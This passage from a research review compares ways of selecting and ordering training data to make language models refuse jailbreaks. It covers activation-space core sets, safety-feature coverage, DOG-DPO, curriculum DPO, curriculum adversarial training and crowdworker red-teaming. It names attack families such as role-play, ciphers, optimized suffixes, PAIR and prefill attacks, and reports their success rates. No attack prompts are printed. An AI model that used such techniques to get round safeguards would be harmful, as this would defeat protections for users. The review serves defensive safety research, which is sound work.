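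But isolated examples can also be the most useful ones. *In Defense of Core-set* (Kim and Shin, 2022) found that sparse regions of the data tended to contain more informative examples than dense ones. Kim and Shin changed the core-set method to choose mainly from sparse regions, which is almost the opposite of removing outliers. Distance alone cannot distinguish a rare technique from a damaged prompt. Selecting by distance can also miss a rare class that lies close to common ones, which may be why the core set built by Hassan and colleagues contained no non-medical emergencies.

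Sener and Savarese's exact search can leave a few points uncovered, but they set the limit at one in 10,000, which allows none in a pool of 1,494. A higher limit would exclude more damaged prompts, but also any new technique that appears in only one or two prompts. With a budget of about 100 prompts, it is simpler for a person to read the selected ones and replace any that are bad.

### 1,494 jailbreaks in activation space

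*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* tests farthest-point sampling on jailbreaks. Its candidate pool has 1,494 prompts from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. The prompts use techniques such as role-play, ciphers, translation, ASCII art and optimized suffixes. The researchers ran each prompt through Mistral-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, and recorded the layer 15 activations at the last token. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, to reduce each activation vector to 25 numbers while preserving 73% of the variance.

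In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, attacks from different papers overlap substantially, and prompts with very different wording often lie close together. This fits the idea that robustness carries over between families through shared representations. However, two groups can overlap in two dimensions and be far apart in a third, so the plot may exaggerate the similarity. A better measure would be how often a prompt's nearest neighbour in the 25-dimensional space comes from a different paper. Some overlap is also expected because several papers use related techniques. For example, two of the 32 papers are about translating requests into other languages, and another two introduce the closely related PAIR and TAP.

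The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on core sets of 50 to 100 attack prompts and, separately, on random sets of the same sizes. They tested each model on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and on 2,000 prompts that combine two to five named techniques, such as role-play, obfuscation and a required output format. GPT-4.1 judged the responses. The table gives the number of explicit refusals.

| Budget | WildJailbreak, core set | WildJailbreak, random | Combined techniques, core set | Combined techniques, random |
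|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The core set did better in all twelve comparisons, but never by much. At a budget of 100, the model trained on it refused 24.9% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 23.1% for random choice. On the combined techniques, the rates were 47.0% and 45.3%. If the two models' results are treated as independent samples, these gaps are 1.4 and 1.1 standard errors, and none of the other ten is larger than 1.4. Both models answered the same prompts, so the sampling error is probably smaller than this. But the calculation also leaves out variation between random draws and between training runs.

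The gain is probably real but small. The twelve comparisons are not independent, so winning all of them is weaker evidence than the 1 in 4,096 probability calculated for independent comparisons would suggest. Each pair of models supplies two of the comparisons, so there are only six pairs. Farthest-point sampling from a fixed starting prompt also produces nested sets, so the 60 prompts include the earlier 50. Even six independent wins would have a 1 in 64 probability by chance. The paper reports no repeated draws, training seeds or error bars for this experiment, although it gives a spread for random selection in its mathematics experiments.

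The number of prompts mattered much more than how they were chosen. Going from 50 to 60 prompts raised refusals on WildJailbreak from 141 to 388 with the core set and from 125 to 376 with random choice. At any budget, the core set produced at most 37 more refusals than random choice. Each additional attack prompt also brought two more harmless ones and more training steps, so the jump does not come only from the wider range of attacks. The jump is still far from what Sener and Savarese's bound would suggest, perhaps because the bound assumes the model has already learned its training examples perfectly.

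The table also shows how many extra random prompts would make up for not selecting. On WildJailbreak, 70 selected prompts produced as many refusals as 80 random ones (402), and 80 selected prompts as many as 90 random ones (437). On the combined techniques, about three extra random prompts would have been enough at any budget. Ten more jailbreaks take almost no effort to add when the pool already has 1,494 and every training response is a stock refusal. Selection would be worth more if each added prompt increased over-refusal, but the experiment did not measure over-refusal.

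Neither test holds out a jailbreak family. WildJailbreak is a new source, but its techniques overlap with those in the pool, as do the techniques in the combined prompts. The core set covers the pool more evenly than a random set does, but this experiment cannot show whether that helps against a technique the pool lacks.

### Is text similarity a worse guide?

*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* also argues that covering the activation space works better than covering a range of texts or attack categories. The jailbreak experiment does not test this, because it compares the method only with random choice. Other obvious comparisons would be drawing about three prompts from each of the 32 papers, or farthest-point sampling on text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a vector.

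The argument rests partly on the overlap in the plot and partly on a mathematics experiment. There, the researchers grouped 50,000 worked solutions by their text embeddings and trained Llama-3-8B on one group at a time. No group beat a random set of similar size by even one percentage point on average. Selecting solutions along a direction in the model's activations did better. But each group contained only similar texts, whereas a core set is meant to cover the whole range, so the result is weak evidence about whether text embeddings could produce a good core set of jailbreaks.

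Distance between activations also reflects differences that may not affect refusal, such as a prompt's language, length and topic. PCA doesn't reliably remove these differences, because it keeps the directions with the most variance whether or not they affect refusal. Two prompts could be far apart because one is in French and the other in English, even though the model refuses both. Farthest-point sampling would then fill part of the core set with prompts that the model already handles safely.

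### Covering interpretable safety features

Li and colleagues try to count only the differences relevant to safety. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features. For example, one feature in the experiment responds to biological weapons and another to question marks.

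The method first runs prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and records which features each one activates at any point in its text. It then compares how often each feature is active in safety data and in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions:

$$\mathrm{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

Here pⱼ is the share of prompts in each collection that activate feature j. Li and colleagues also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A feature active in 10% of safety prompts and 1% of ordinary ones scores 2.4, while a feature active in 1% and 0.1% scores 2.3, so a rare feature can score almost as high as a common one. The method treats every feature with a positive score as a safety feature.

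Finally, it builds the training set by repeatedly adding the prompt that covers the most new safety features per word:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_i} \frac{\mathrm{NewCov}(x_i)}{|x_i|}$$

NewCov is the number of safety features in the prompt that no previously chosen prompt covers, and |xᵢ| is the number of words. When prompts tie, the method picks the one whose new features have the higher total score. Dividing by length matters because long prompts activate more features. A 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked 8th in the pool, while a 212-word request that repeatedly returned to justifying violent protest ranked 18,773rd.

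This rule offers some protection against outliers, because being unusual doesn't make a prompt more likely to be chosen unless it activates new safety features. The protection is imperfect because the list includes features with little connection to safety, such as one for health statistics.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core, a collection of about 26,000 generated harmful requests. They trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could follow instructions but had no prior safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on two safety benchmarks, each with jailbreaks and plain requests.

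| Selection | S-Eval jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | S-Eval plain requests | SALAD-Bench plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.3 | 19.7 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 24.4 | 17.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Most new features | 16.9 | 11.8 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Most new features per word | 17.3 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Fewest new features | 26.4 | 21.8 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

Choosing examples by new features per word nearly halved the rate of harmful responses to SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, a much larger gain than farthest-point sampling gave on Mistral-7B. Clustering text embeddings helped little, which is more direct evidence against selecting by text similarity than the mathematics experiment provides. However, the clustering method picks typical examples from each cluster, while feature selection picks unusual ones, which Li and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the difference.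 Text embeddings might have done better with a method that also selected for wide coverage.

Li and colleagues also take the results of choosing the examples that add the fewest new features as evidence that coverage matters. Training on those examples did worse than training on randomly chosen ones on both sets of jailbreaks, as expected, but better on both sets of plain requests. Coverage may therefore help mainly against jailbreaks. Li and colleagues report only one result for each method, with no error bars.

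The training settings had a larger effect than selection here too. Li and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison partly because they bring out differences between datasets. In their main experiments, they used a learning rate ten times as high and 2,400 random prompts from the same collection. The model then gave harmful responses to 2.5% of the SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, compared with 10.0% for the best selected set in the table. But it refused almost half of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal tests.

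The comparison of selection methods does not include over-refusal. The closest evidence comes from the main experiments, where every training set had 2,400 prompts and the harmful prompts came from TRIDENT-Edge, a related collection. The percentages are averages over these experiments' safety and over-refusal tests.

| Training data | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
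|---|---|---|
| Random harmful prompts | 97.7 | 48.0 |
| Selected harmful prompts | 97.9 | 43.5 |
| 1,200 selected harmful and 1,200 harmless | 95.6 | 72.3 |
| Harmless prompts only | 72.6 | 81.9 |

With harmful prompts alone, selection made almost no difference to safety and increased over-refusal by 4.4 points. The large drop in over-refusal came from replacing half of the harmful prompts with harmless ones. To make the harmless prompts, one language model rewrote a prompt until a guard model flagged it, while another language model checked that it was still harmless.

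Li and colleagues call the mixed set Less is Safer. They credit its success to both selection and the harmless prompts, but they do not report a model trained on 1,200 random harmful prompts and the same 1,200 harmless ones. That comparison would show how much selection contributes. It might contribute little, because 1,200 random prompts already cover 71% of the features that a language model labelled as related to safety, compared with 92% for the selected 1,200.

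The mixed set also did well on Qwen3.5-9B, even though its prompts were chosen with Llama's features. Li and colleagues conclude that their method is not tied to a particular model. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* argues instead that a model's training data should be chosen from its own representations, and it shows that Llama and Qwen organize mathematics problems along different directions. Researchers could settle the question for jailbreaks by training one model on two core sets, one chosen from its own activations and the other from a different model's.

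### Comparing safe and harmful responses

When the training data consist of preference pairs, a selection method can compare what each pair would teach the model instead of comparing prompts. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, represent each pair by the difference between the model's average activations for the preferred response and for the rejected one:

$$z_i = h(x_i, y_i^{+}) - h(x_i, y_i^{-})$$

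Here h is the last layer's activation vector, averaged over the response tokens. Two pairs with similar difference vectors push the model in a similar direction, so the second pair probably adds little.

The pool combines five preference datasets totaling 259,000 pairs. The method applies PCA to the difference vectors of the largest dataset to find 50 main directions, then looks in each of the other datasets for directions that these 50 do not capture. Each pair gets a feature vector φᵢ, which records how strongly its difference vector points along each direction. For directions specific to one dataset, the method gives less weight to pairs that are unusual within that dataset, which reduces the influence of outliers but could also underweight a rare but useful pair.

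The selection rule favours pairs that have a strong signal and differ from those already chosen. It measures the strength of a pair as qᵢ, the length of φᵢ, and builds a matrix with the entries

$$L_{ij} = q_i q_j K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

K is 1 for identical pairs and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The method repeatedly adds the pair that most increases the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, with a small bonus for signal strength. For two pairs, the determinant is

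$$\det L = q_1^2 q_2^2\,(1 - K_{12}^2)$$

If both strengths are 1, the determinant is 0 for two identical pairs, 0.19 for two pairs with a similarity of 0.9, and 1 for two completely different pairs. The determinant depends on every pair in the set, whereas the k-center objective depends only on the worst-covered point.

The table compares selection methods for two small models. Attack success rates are averages over four benchmarks, and over-refusal is the percentage of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. "Strength only" is a version without the determinant.

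| Selection | ASR, Llama-3.2-3B, 10,000 pairs | ASR, Llama-3.2-3B, 30,000 pairs | Over-refusal, Llama-3.2-3B, 30,000 pairs | ASR, Gemma-3-1B, 10,000 pairs | ASR, Gemma-3-1B, 30,000 pairs | Over-refusal, Gemma-3-1B, 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.1 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 24.4 |
| Clustering | 9.3 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 28.7 | 25.2 | 24.2 |
| Strength only | 9.2 | 3.9 | 15.6 | 27.3 | 23.1 | 20.6 |
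| DOG-DPO | 4.4 | 3.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 22.3 |

Without preference training, attack success rates were 25.4% for Llama and 38.5% for Gemma. With 30,000 pairs, DOG-DPO reduced Llama's rate to 3.4%, compared with 18.9% for randomly chosen pairs. Over-refusal was about the same for both, which makes this the strongest result for any of the three selectors. XSTest may still understate over-refusal, since its prompts contain alarming words but not jailbreak framings.

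DOG-DPO's advantage over random selection was smaller in absolute terms on Llama-3.1-8B. Training on 30,000 randomly selected pairs cut AutoDAN's success rate from 81.7% to 6.5%, and DOG-DPO cut it to 0.2%. On WildJailbreak, the success rate was 7.0% with random selection and 3.5% with DOG-DPO, a difference of seven prompts out of 200. Zhang and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so small differences like this one may not be reliable.

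Adding diversity helped more with the smaller training budget. With 10,000 pairs, adding the determinant lowered the average attack success rate by 4.8 points on Llama and 3.8 on Gemma compared with strength alone. With 30,000 pairs, the improvement was half a point or less on both models. The difference could be larger on individual benchmarks. On Llama with 30,000 pairs, the keyword-judged attack success rate on HarmBench was 23.5% with strength alone and 9.0% with the determinant.

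The mix of datasets may explain some of the remaining advantage over random choice. Only one of the five datasets is specifically about jailbreaks, and its 6,410 pairs make up 2.5% of the pool, so a random 30,000 pairs would contain about 740 of them. Zhang and colleagues report that DOG-DPO draws more evenly on the five datasets, so its training set may contain many more jailbreak pairs. The strength-only version in the table also rescales its scores within each dataset, which prevents one dataset from dominating. In a separate test, ranking pairs by strength without this rescaling raised AutoDAN's success rate from 2.9% to 21.4%.

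A fairer random baseline would draw the same number of pairs from each dataset. The smallest has 5,721 pairs, so drawing that many from each would give about 28,600, close to the budget of 30,000. If that baseline did nearly as well as DOG-DPO, a developer could balance the sources and skip the geometric selection.

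## Ordering training data from easy to hard

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether ordering training examples from easy to hard, rather than selecting among them, makes a model more robust to jailbreaks it has never seen. The paper's method, Staged-Competence, did much better than training in random order, but it also changes how often the model sees each example and what it is compared with during training.

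### How the method works

The experiment uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a safe response y⁺ and a harmful response y⁻. DPO raises the probability of the safe response relative to the harmful one, and measures the change against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

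Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives to response y after prompt x. The subscript θ marks the model in training, and "ref" marks the reference model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which is 0.1 in this experiment, controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe response and halves that of the harmful one, the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. As the bracket grows, the loss approaches zero and the pair has less effect on training.

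Kumar and colleagues started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the refusal behaviour. To rank the pairs, they had each model write its own response ŷ to every training prompt. A small text-embedding model then turned the three responses into vectors e, and the score is

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

where the cosine is higher for more similar texts. If the model's own response has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe response and 0.4 to the harmful one, the score is 0.3 and the pair counts as easy. With the similarities swapped, the score is −0.3 and the pair counts as hard. This takes one response per prompt, compared with the 64 that Gupta and colleagues sampled, but it is a rough measure. An explanation of lock-picking and the same explanation without its crucial step would have nearly the same embedding.

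The training order follows a competence schedule, which Platanios and colleagues developed in 2019 for machine translation. At step t of T, each batch comes from the easiest share c(t) of the pairs:

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

The starting share c₀ is 0.01. A quarter of the way through training, c is √(0.9999 × 0.25 + 0.0001), or about 0.5, so the easier half of the pairs is eligible. The harder half becomes eligible over the remaining three quarters of training.

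Easy pairs are eligible for longer, so the model also sees them more often. Suppose each batch is a uniform random draw from the eligible pairs and training is as long as five passes through the data. A pair with difficulty rank d, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, then appears about

$$5\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 10(1-d)$$

times, where u is t/T and the small c₀ is ignored. The easiest pairs appear ten times and those in the middle five times. Pairs in the hardest tenth appear half a time on average, so the model never sees many of them. The schedule is therefore partly a selection rule that favours easy data.

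Staged-Competence splits the sorted data into three buckets of about 2,460 pairs each, from easiest to hardest, and trains on one bucket at a time with a separate competence schedule for each. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next. This resets the bracket in the DPO formula to zero, so training again makes large updates to the model. An earlier method, Curri-DPO, also has three stages with updated references, but it shuffles the pairs within each stage. It was designed for prompts with four ranked responses, where pairing the best response with the worst makes an easy pair and pairing it with the second-best makes a hard one. Unlike the score m, that ranking cannot be used to compare pairs from different prompts.

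### Results on attacks absent from training

Kumar and colleagues took the training data from two public preference datasets and removed the many pairs with wrong safety labels. None of the data came from the attacks used for testing, so the models could not have learned those attacks' wording. The tests included three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI) and five jailbreak methods. The five methods represent only about three families, because GCG, BEAST and an adaptive random search all add an optimized suffix. The other two are PAIR and prefill, which starts the model's response with the first 20 tokens of a known harmful one.

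The table compares Staged-Competence with standard DPO, which trains in random order with a fixed reference model. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs with different seeds.

| Model | Harmful responses, standard DPO | Harmful responses, Staged-Competence | ASR, standard DPO | ASR, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.2 | 13.9 | 33.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.1 | 13.3 | 48.0 | 31.2 |
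| Yi-1.5-9B | 10.3 | 2.6 | 30.8 | 8.8 |
| Average | 23.5 | 9.9 | 37.4 | 20.9 |

Staged-Competence had a lower attack success rate for every combination of model and attack. The smallest gain was against PAIR on Llama, where the two methods were within one standard deviation. PAIR, BEAST and the adaptive search optimized their prompts against each trained model, so the improvement is not limited to attacks designed for a different model. However, these three tests used only 40 harmful requests each.

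A test on held-back pairs from the training datasets would not have shown most of the improvement. The share of those pairs where the model gave the safe response the higher probability rose by only 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points.

The gain against prefill attacks may come from changes deeper in the response. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first few words of the response, so a model that resists only at those words has little protection. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in harmful responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence.

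Over-refusal on XSTest stayed between 0% and 1.6% with both methods. But Kumar and colleagues did not test harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and Gupta and colleagues' models often refused such prompts. Models trained with Staged-Competence scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on MMLU than those trained with standard DPO.

### Rare topics, less data and larger models

Staged-Competence reduced harmful responses by more percentage points on topics that were rare in training than on common ones. Topics that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. On these rare topics, the rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, while on common topics it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of the training prompts, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

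In relative terms, though, the reduction was about the same for rare topics (75%) and common ones (73%). Rare topics improved by more percentage points because standard DPO did worse on them. The topic figures also imply an overall harmful response rate of about 5.6% for Staged-Competence, well below the 9.9% in the main results, so the two sets of results probably come from different training runs. A rare topic also differs from a held-out jailbreak family, since the wording of the request may be ordinary.

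Kumar and colleagues also trained on random subsets of each bucket. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the three sets of harmful requests, from a single run per row and model.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all data | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| Staged-Competence, 50% of data | 12.3 | 46.0 |
| Staged-Competence, 75% of data | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Staged-Competence, all data | 11.4 | 4.0 |

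Staged-Competence with 75% of the data beat standard DPO with all of it on both models. With 50%, it still beat standard DPO on Llama but did much worse on Qwen. Standard DPO, which uses random order, was not run on the smaller sets, so the table does not show whether it would have lost more from the cut. Single runs are also unreliable here. Qwen's result with all the data was 4.0%, but it averaged 13.3% over three seeds in the main experiment, which split the data slightly differently.

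On a dataset about four times larger, built from the BeaverTails collection, Staged-Competence reduced harmful responses from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. With either order, Llama was far less safe than after training on the smaller dataset, so the choice of data mattered more than the order.

Staged-Competence's advantage over standard DPO grew with model size. On versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, it lowered the rate of harmful responses by 1.6, 13 and 29 percentage points. Its rate stayed between 2% and 8% at every size, while standard DPO's rose as the models grew. This comparison used one seed, and the 8B model came from a different developer, who may have removed its refusals differently.

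The gains were far smaller for models that still had their original safety training, as models usually do when a developer adds jailbreak data. Averaged over the three models and three sets of requests, harmful responses fell from 2.1% with standard DPO to 1.3% with Staged-Competence. The largest change was for Llama on SorryBench, from 6.7% to 3.8%. These tests used requests that such models already refuse almost every time. Jailbreaks would have left more room for improvement, but Kumar and colleagues report no jailbreak results for these models.

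### How much comes from the order?

Kumar and colleagues also trained models with only parts of the method. "Sorted" means a fixed easy-to-hard order in a single stage, and "competence schedule" means the schedule without stages or updated references. The prefill and GCG columns give attack success rates averaged over the three models, and the other columns give harmful response rates, all in percent.

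| Training | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Average | Prefill | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 | 45.3 | 23.9 |
| Sorted | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 40.8 | 18.9 |
| Curri-DPO | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| Competence schedule | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 14.6 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 | 22.6 | 8.8 |

Sorting, the closest test of order alone, lowered harmful responses by 4.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 for the full method. The competence schedule lowered them by nearly 10 points without stages, and by about 9 when added to the stages and reference updates of Curri-DPO. It therefore seems to be the most important component, but its advantage over plain sorting comes mostly from Qwen, where it did almost 16 points better. It did about 2 points better on Yi and about 2 points worse on Llama.

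The competence schedule combines an easy-to-hard order with many repetitions of easy pairs. A developer could separate these effects by training in random order but repeating each pair as often as the schedule does. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from giving the hardest pairs less weight.

Curri-DPO also combines two changes, updating the reference model and putting the easiest bucket first. Its average is almost the same as with plain sorting, so there is little sign that the updates add a separate benefit, though they may explain its better result against prefill attacks. Updating the reference model also allows the trained model to move further from its starting point. Staged-Competence produced a gap between the log-probabilities of safe and harmful responses about 2.5 times as large as the gap with standard DPO. Standard DPO with a lower β or more training might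 have widened the gap too.

None of the five methods trains from hard to easy, or keeps the same three stages but assigns pairs to buckets at random. The most direct control would run Staged-Competence in full with a random difficulty score for each pair. This would keep the repetitions, stages and reference updates, and remove only the ordering by difficulty.

### Other tests of ordering

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a reversed order in *Curriculum-RLAIF*. They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on pairs of responses and used its scores to train a chat model by reinforcement learning. Easy pairs contain one response written under instructions to be good and one written under instructions to be bad. Hard pairs contain two ordinary responses to the same prompt, and medium pairs contain one ordinary response and one instructed response. They measured how often GPT-4o judged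 the trained chat model's responses to be more harmless than the original model's.

| Order of the stages | Gemma-1-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 92% | 93% |
| Shuffled | 85% | 86% |
| Hard to easy | 82% | 80% |

All three rows use the same data, so this is better evidence for an effect of order than the ablations of Staged-Competence. But the shuffled version rearranges whole stages, and the comparison omits the usual practice of mixing all the pairs together. The reward model may also be sensitive to the data it trains on last. In the reversed order, training ends on the artificial pairs, which least resemble the chat model's real responses. Lin and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

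Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that leaving out hard examples mattered more than ordering examples by difficulty. They ranked preference pairs from easy to hard using the loss of models trained on other parts of the data. Across four models and two datasets, DPO on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order. Including the hardest pairs made the models worse. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not prevent the decline, so mislabelled pairs are probably not the main cause.

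Gao and colleagues measured helpfulness, and a hard choice between two helpful answers may have little in common with a hard safety pair. Still, their result is consistent with the competence schedule working by reducing exposure to hard pairs. They also found that larger models could use more of the hard data. The best share of the dataset to train on rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model, so a cutoff that suits one model may be too strict for a larger one.

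Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) found no clear effect of training order in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They fine-tuned five models on mixtures of harmless and harmful Arabic prompts, with the harmless prompts first, the harmful prompts first, the two alternating, or all in random order. For each of 15 combinations of model and mixture, they compared the four orders by how much more often the model refused harmful prompts than harmless ones. Random order produced the largest gap in four of the 15, about as many as expected by chance.

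This is weak evidence against ordering, because the training software reshuffled the data by default and the models may not have seen the prompts in the intended order. The experiment also varied when harmful prompts appeared but did not rank them by difficulty. In one later comparison with DPO, a Llama model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts after a run labelled "harmless first" and 74.8% after one labelled "harmful first". Zbib and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that training is fragile, since they used a single seed and did not control the actual order.

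Other experiments vary the order in which a model learns different goals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they could not answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability, while teaching them second preserved it. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), models trained for harmlessness before helpfulness scored 86.25% on average, compared with 82.09% for the reverse order, a difference the paper treats as small. Neither result shows whether easy jailbreaks should come before hard ones.

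### Hardest first, and attacks that grow stronger

Gupta and colleagues also made their models safer by doing almost the opposite of Staged-Competence, training on only the hardest half of their jailbreaks, hardest first. Both approaches may have worked because the models started from different points. Gupta and colleagues' models already refused most jailbreaks, so they had little left to learn from the easy ones. The Staged-Competence models initially gave harmful responses to 73% to 94% of the test requests, so they had to learn refusal almost from scratch, and easy pairs may be a good way to begin. Trying both orders on the same model, before and after safety training, would test this explanation.

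In adversarial training, the developer can also make the attacks themselves harder over time. Howe and colleagues increased the number of GCG search steps k in each round r of R:

$$k = k_{\text{start}} + \frac{r}{R}\,(k_{\text{end}} - k_{\text{start}})$$

An attack that starts at 8 steps and ends at 64 runs for 36 steps at the halfway point. Howe and colleagues strengthened the attack over time because, after several rounds, an attack of fixed strength almost never succeeded and so no longer produced useful training examples. Within each round, they favoured recent attacks and those with the highest loss, so the sampling leaned toward the hardest ones available.

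Training on easy attacks before hard ones is an older idea than jailbreaks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches in steps for tiny pixel changes that make an image classifier mislabel a picture, and more steps usually make a stronger attack. Standard adversarial training uses strong attacks from the start. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) argued that this makes a network overfit to those attacks. They instead began with unaltered images and added one PGD step whenever accuracy had not improved for ten passes through the data.

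The network then lost its robustness to the weaker attacks. In one experiment, accuracy against six-step PGD rose to almost 100% and later fell below 10% as training moved on to stronger attacks. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed attacks of every strength used so far into each batch. They also rounded pixel values to four bits at test time, which leaves an attacker fewer possible changes. The table gives the percentage of test images from two standard datasets that a DenseNet-161 classified correctly under all of their attacks.

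| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Standard, with rounding | 47.0 | 61.9 |
| Curriculum alone | 41.4 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mixed batches and rounding, no curriculum | 35.3 | 41.9 |
| Curriculum and rounding | 61.3 | 67.8 |
| All three | 69.3 | 74.6 |

The full method did much better than standard training, but the curriculum alone did worse. With mixed batches and no rounding, the CIFAR-10 network classified 73.1% of images correctly against PGD attacks of up to seven steps, the strongest in its curriculum. Its accuracy fell to 1.2% when the test included stronger attacks. The curriculum had taught the network to resist the attacks it contained, but most of the protection against stronger ones came from the rounding. Earlier research had broken rounding when it was a network's only defence.

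A later method, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops searching for each training attack soon after finding one that fools the network. As the network improves, the search needs more steps, so the attacks become stronger without a fixed schedule. The paper reports better results than those of Cai and colleagues. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), curriculum methods improve accuracy on unaltered images and shorten training while preserving robustness.

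These techniques did less well in stronger tests. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared them on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Stopping the search early raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.5% to about 86%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to about 46%. Gradually increasing the maximum pixel change made almost no difference, with accuracy under AutoAttack between 48.2% and 48.5%.

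Ordinary training settings affected robustness as much as many of the proposed improvements did. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) matched the gains of nearly all recent methods by stopping standard adversarial training before it overfitted. Pang and colleagues found that slightly changing weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, could lower accuracy under attack by more than 7 points.

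Poorly chosen settings for standard DPO could also explain some of its 13.6-point disadvantage against Staged-Competence. Kumar and colleagues used the same learning rate and β for every method, which keeps the comparison simple, but the best values for one method may not suit another. They chose the number of stages using validation data, and shortened the staged training of Yi-1.5-9B after seeing a slight loss of quality. They do not describe a similar search for standard DPO.

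## Attacks collected from people

Every selection method starts from a pool of candidate attacks, and the people who wrote those attacks have already influenced what the pool contains. In human red-teaming, people attack a model to find its failures, and the developer can then train on what they find. Workers paid by the conversation have a reason to write attacks that take little effort. Contest players look for attacks that score points, and ordinary users may stop at the first trick that works.

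### Paid red-teamers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large collections, 38,961 attacks that Anthropic gathered from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five attacks. In each attack, the worker picked a topic and tried to get harmful text out of a chatbot, usually within four turns. At every turn the chatbot gave two responses, and the worker chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a response is, and used the scores to train safer chatbots.

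About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so a random sample of the dataset mostly reflects their habits. Some saved time with templates, such as asking for an insulting word for one group after another.

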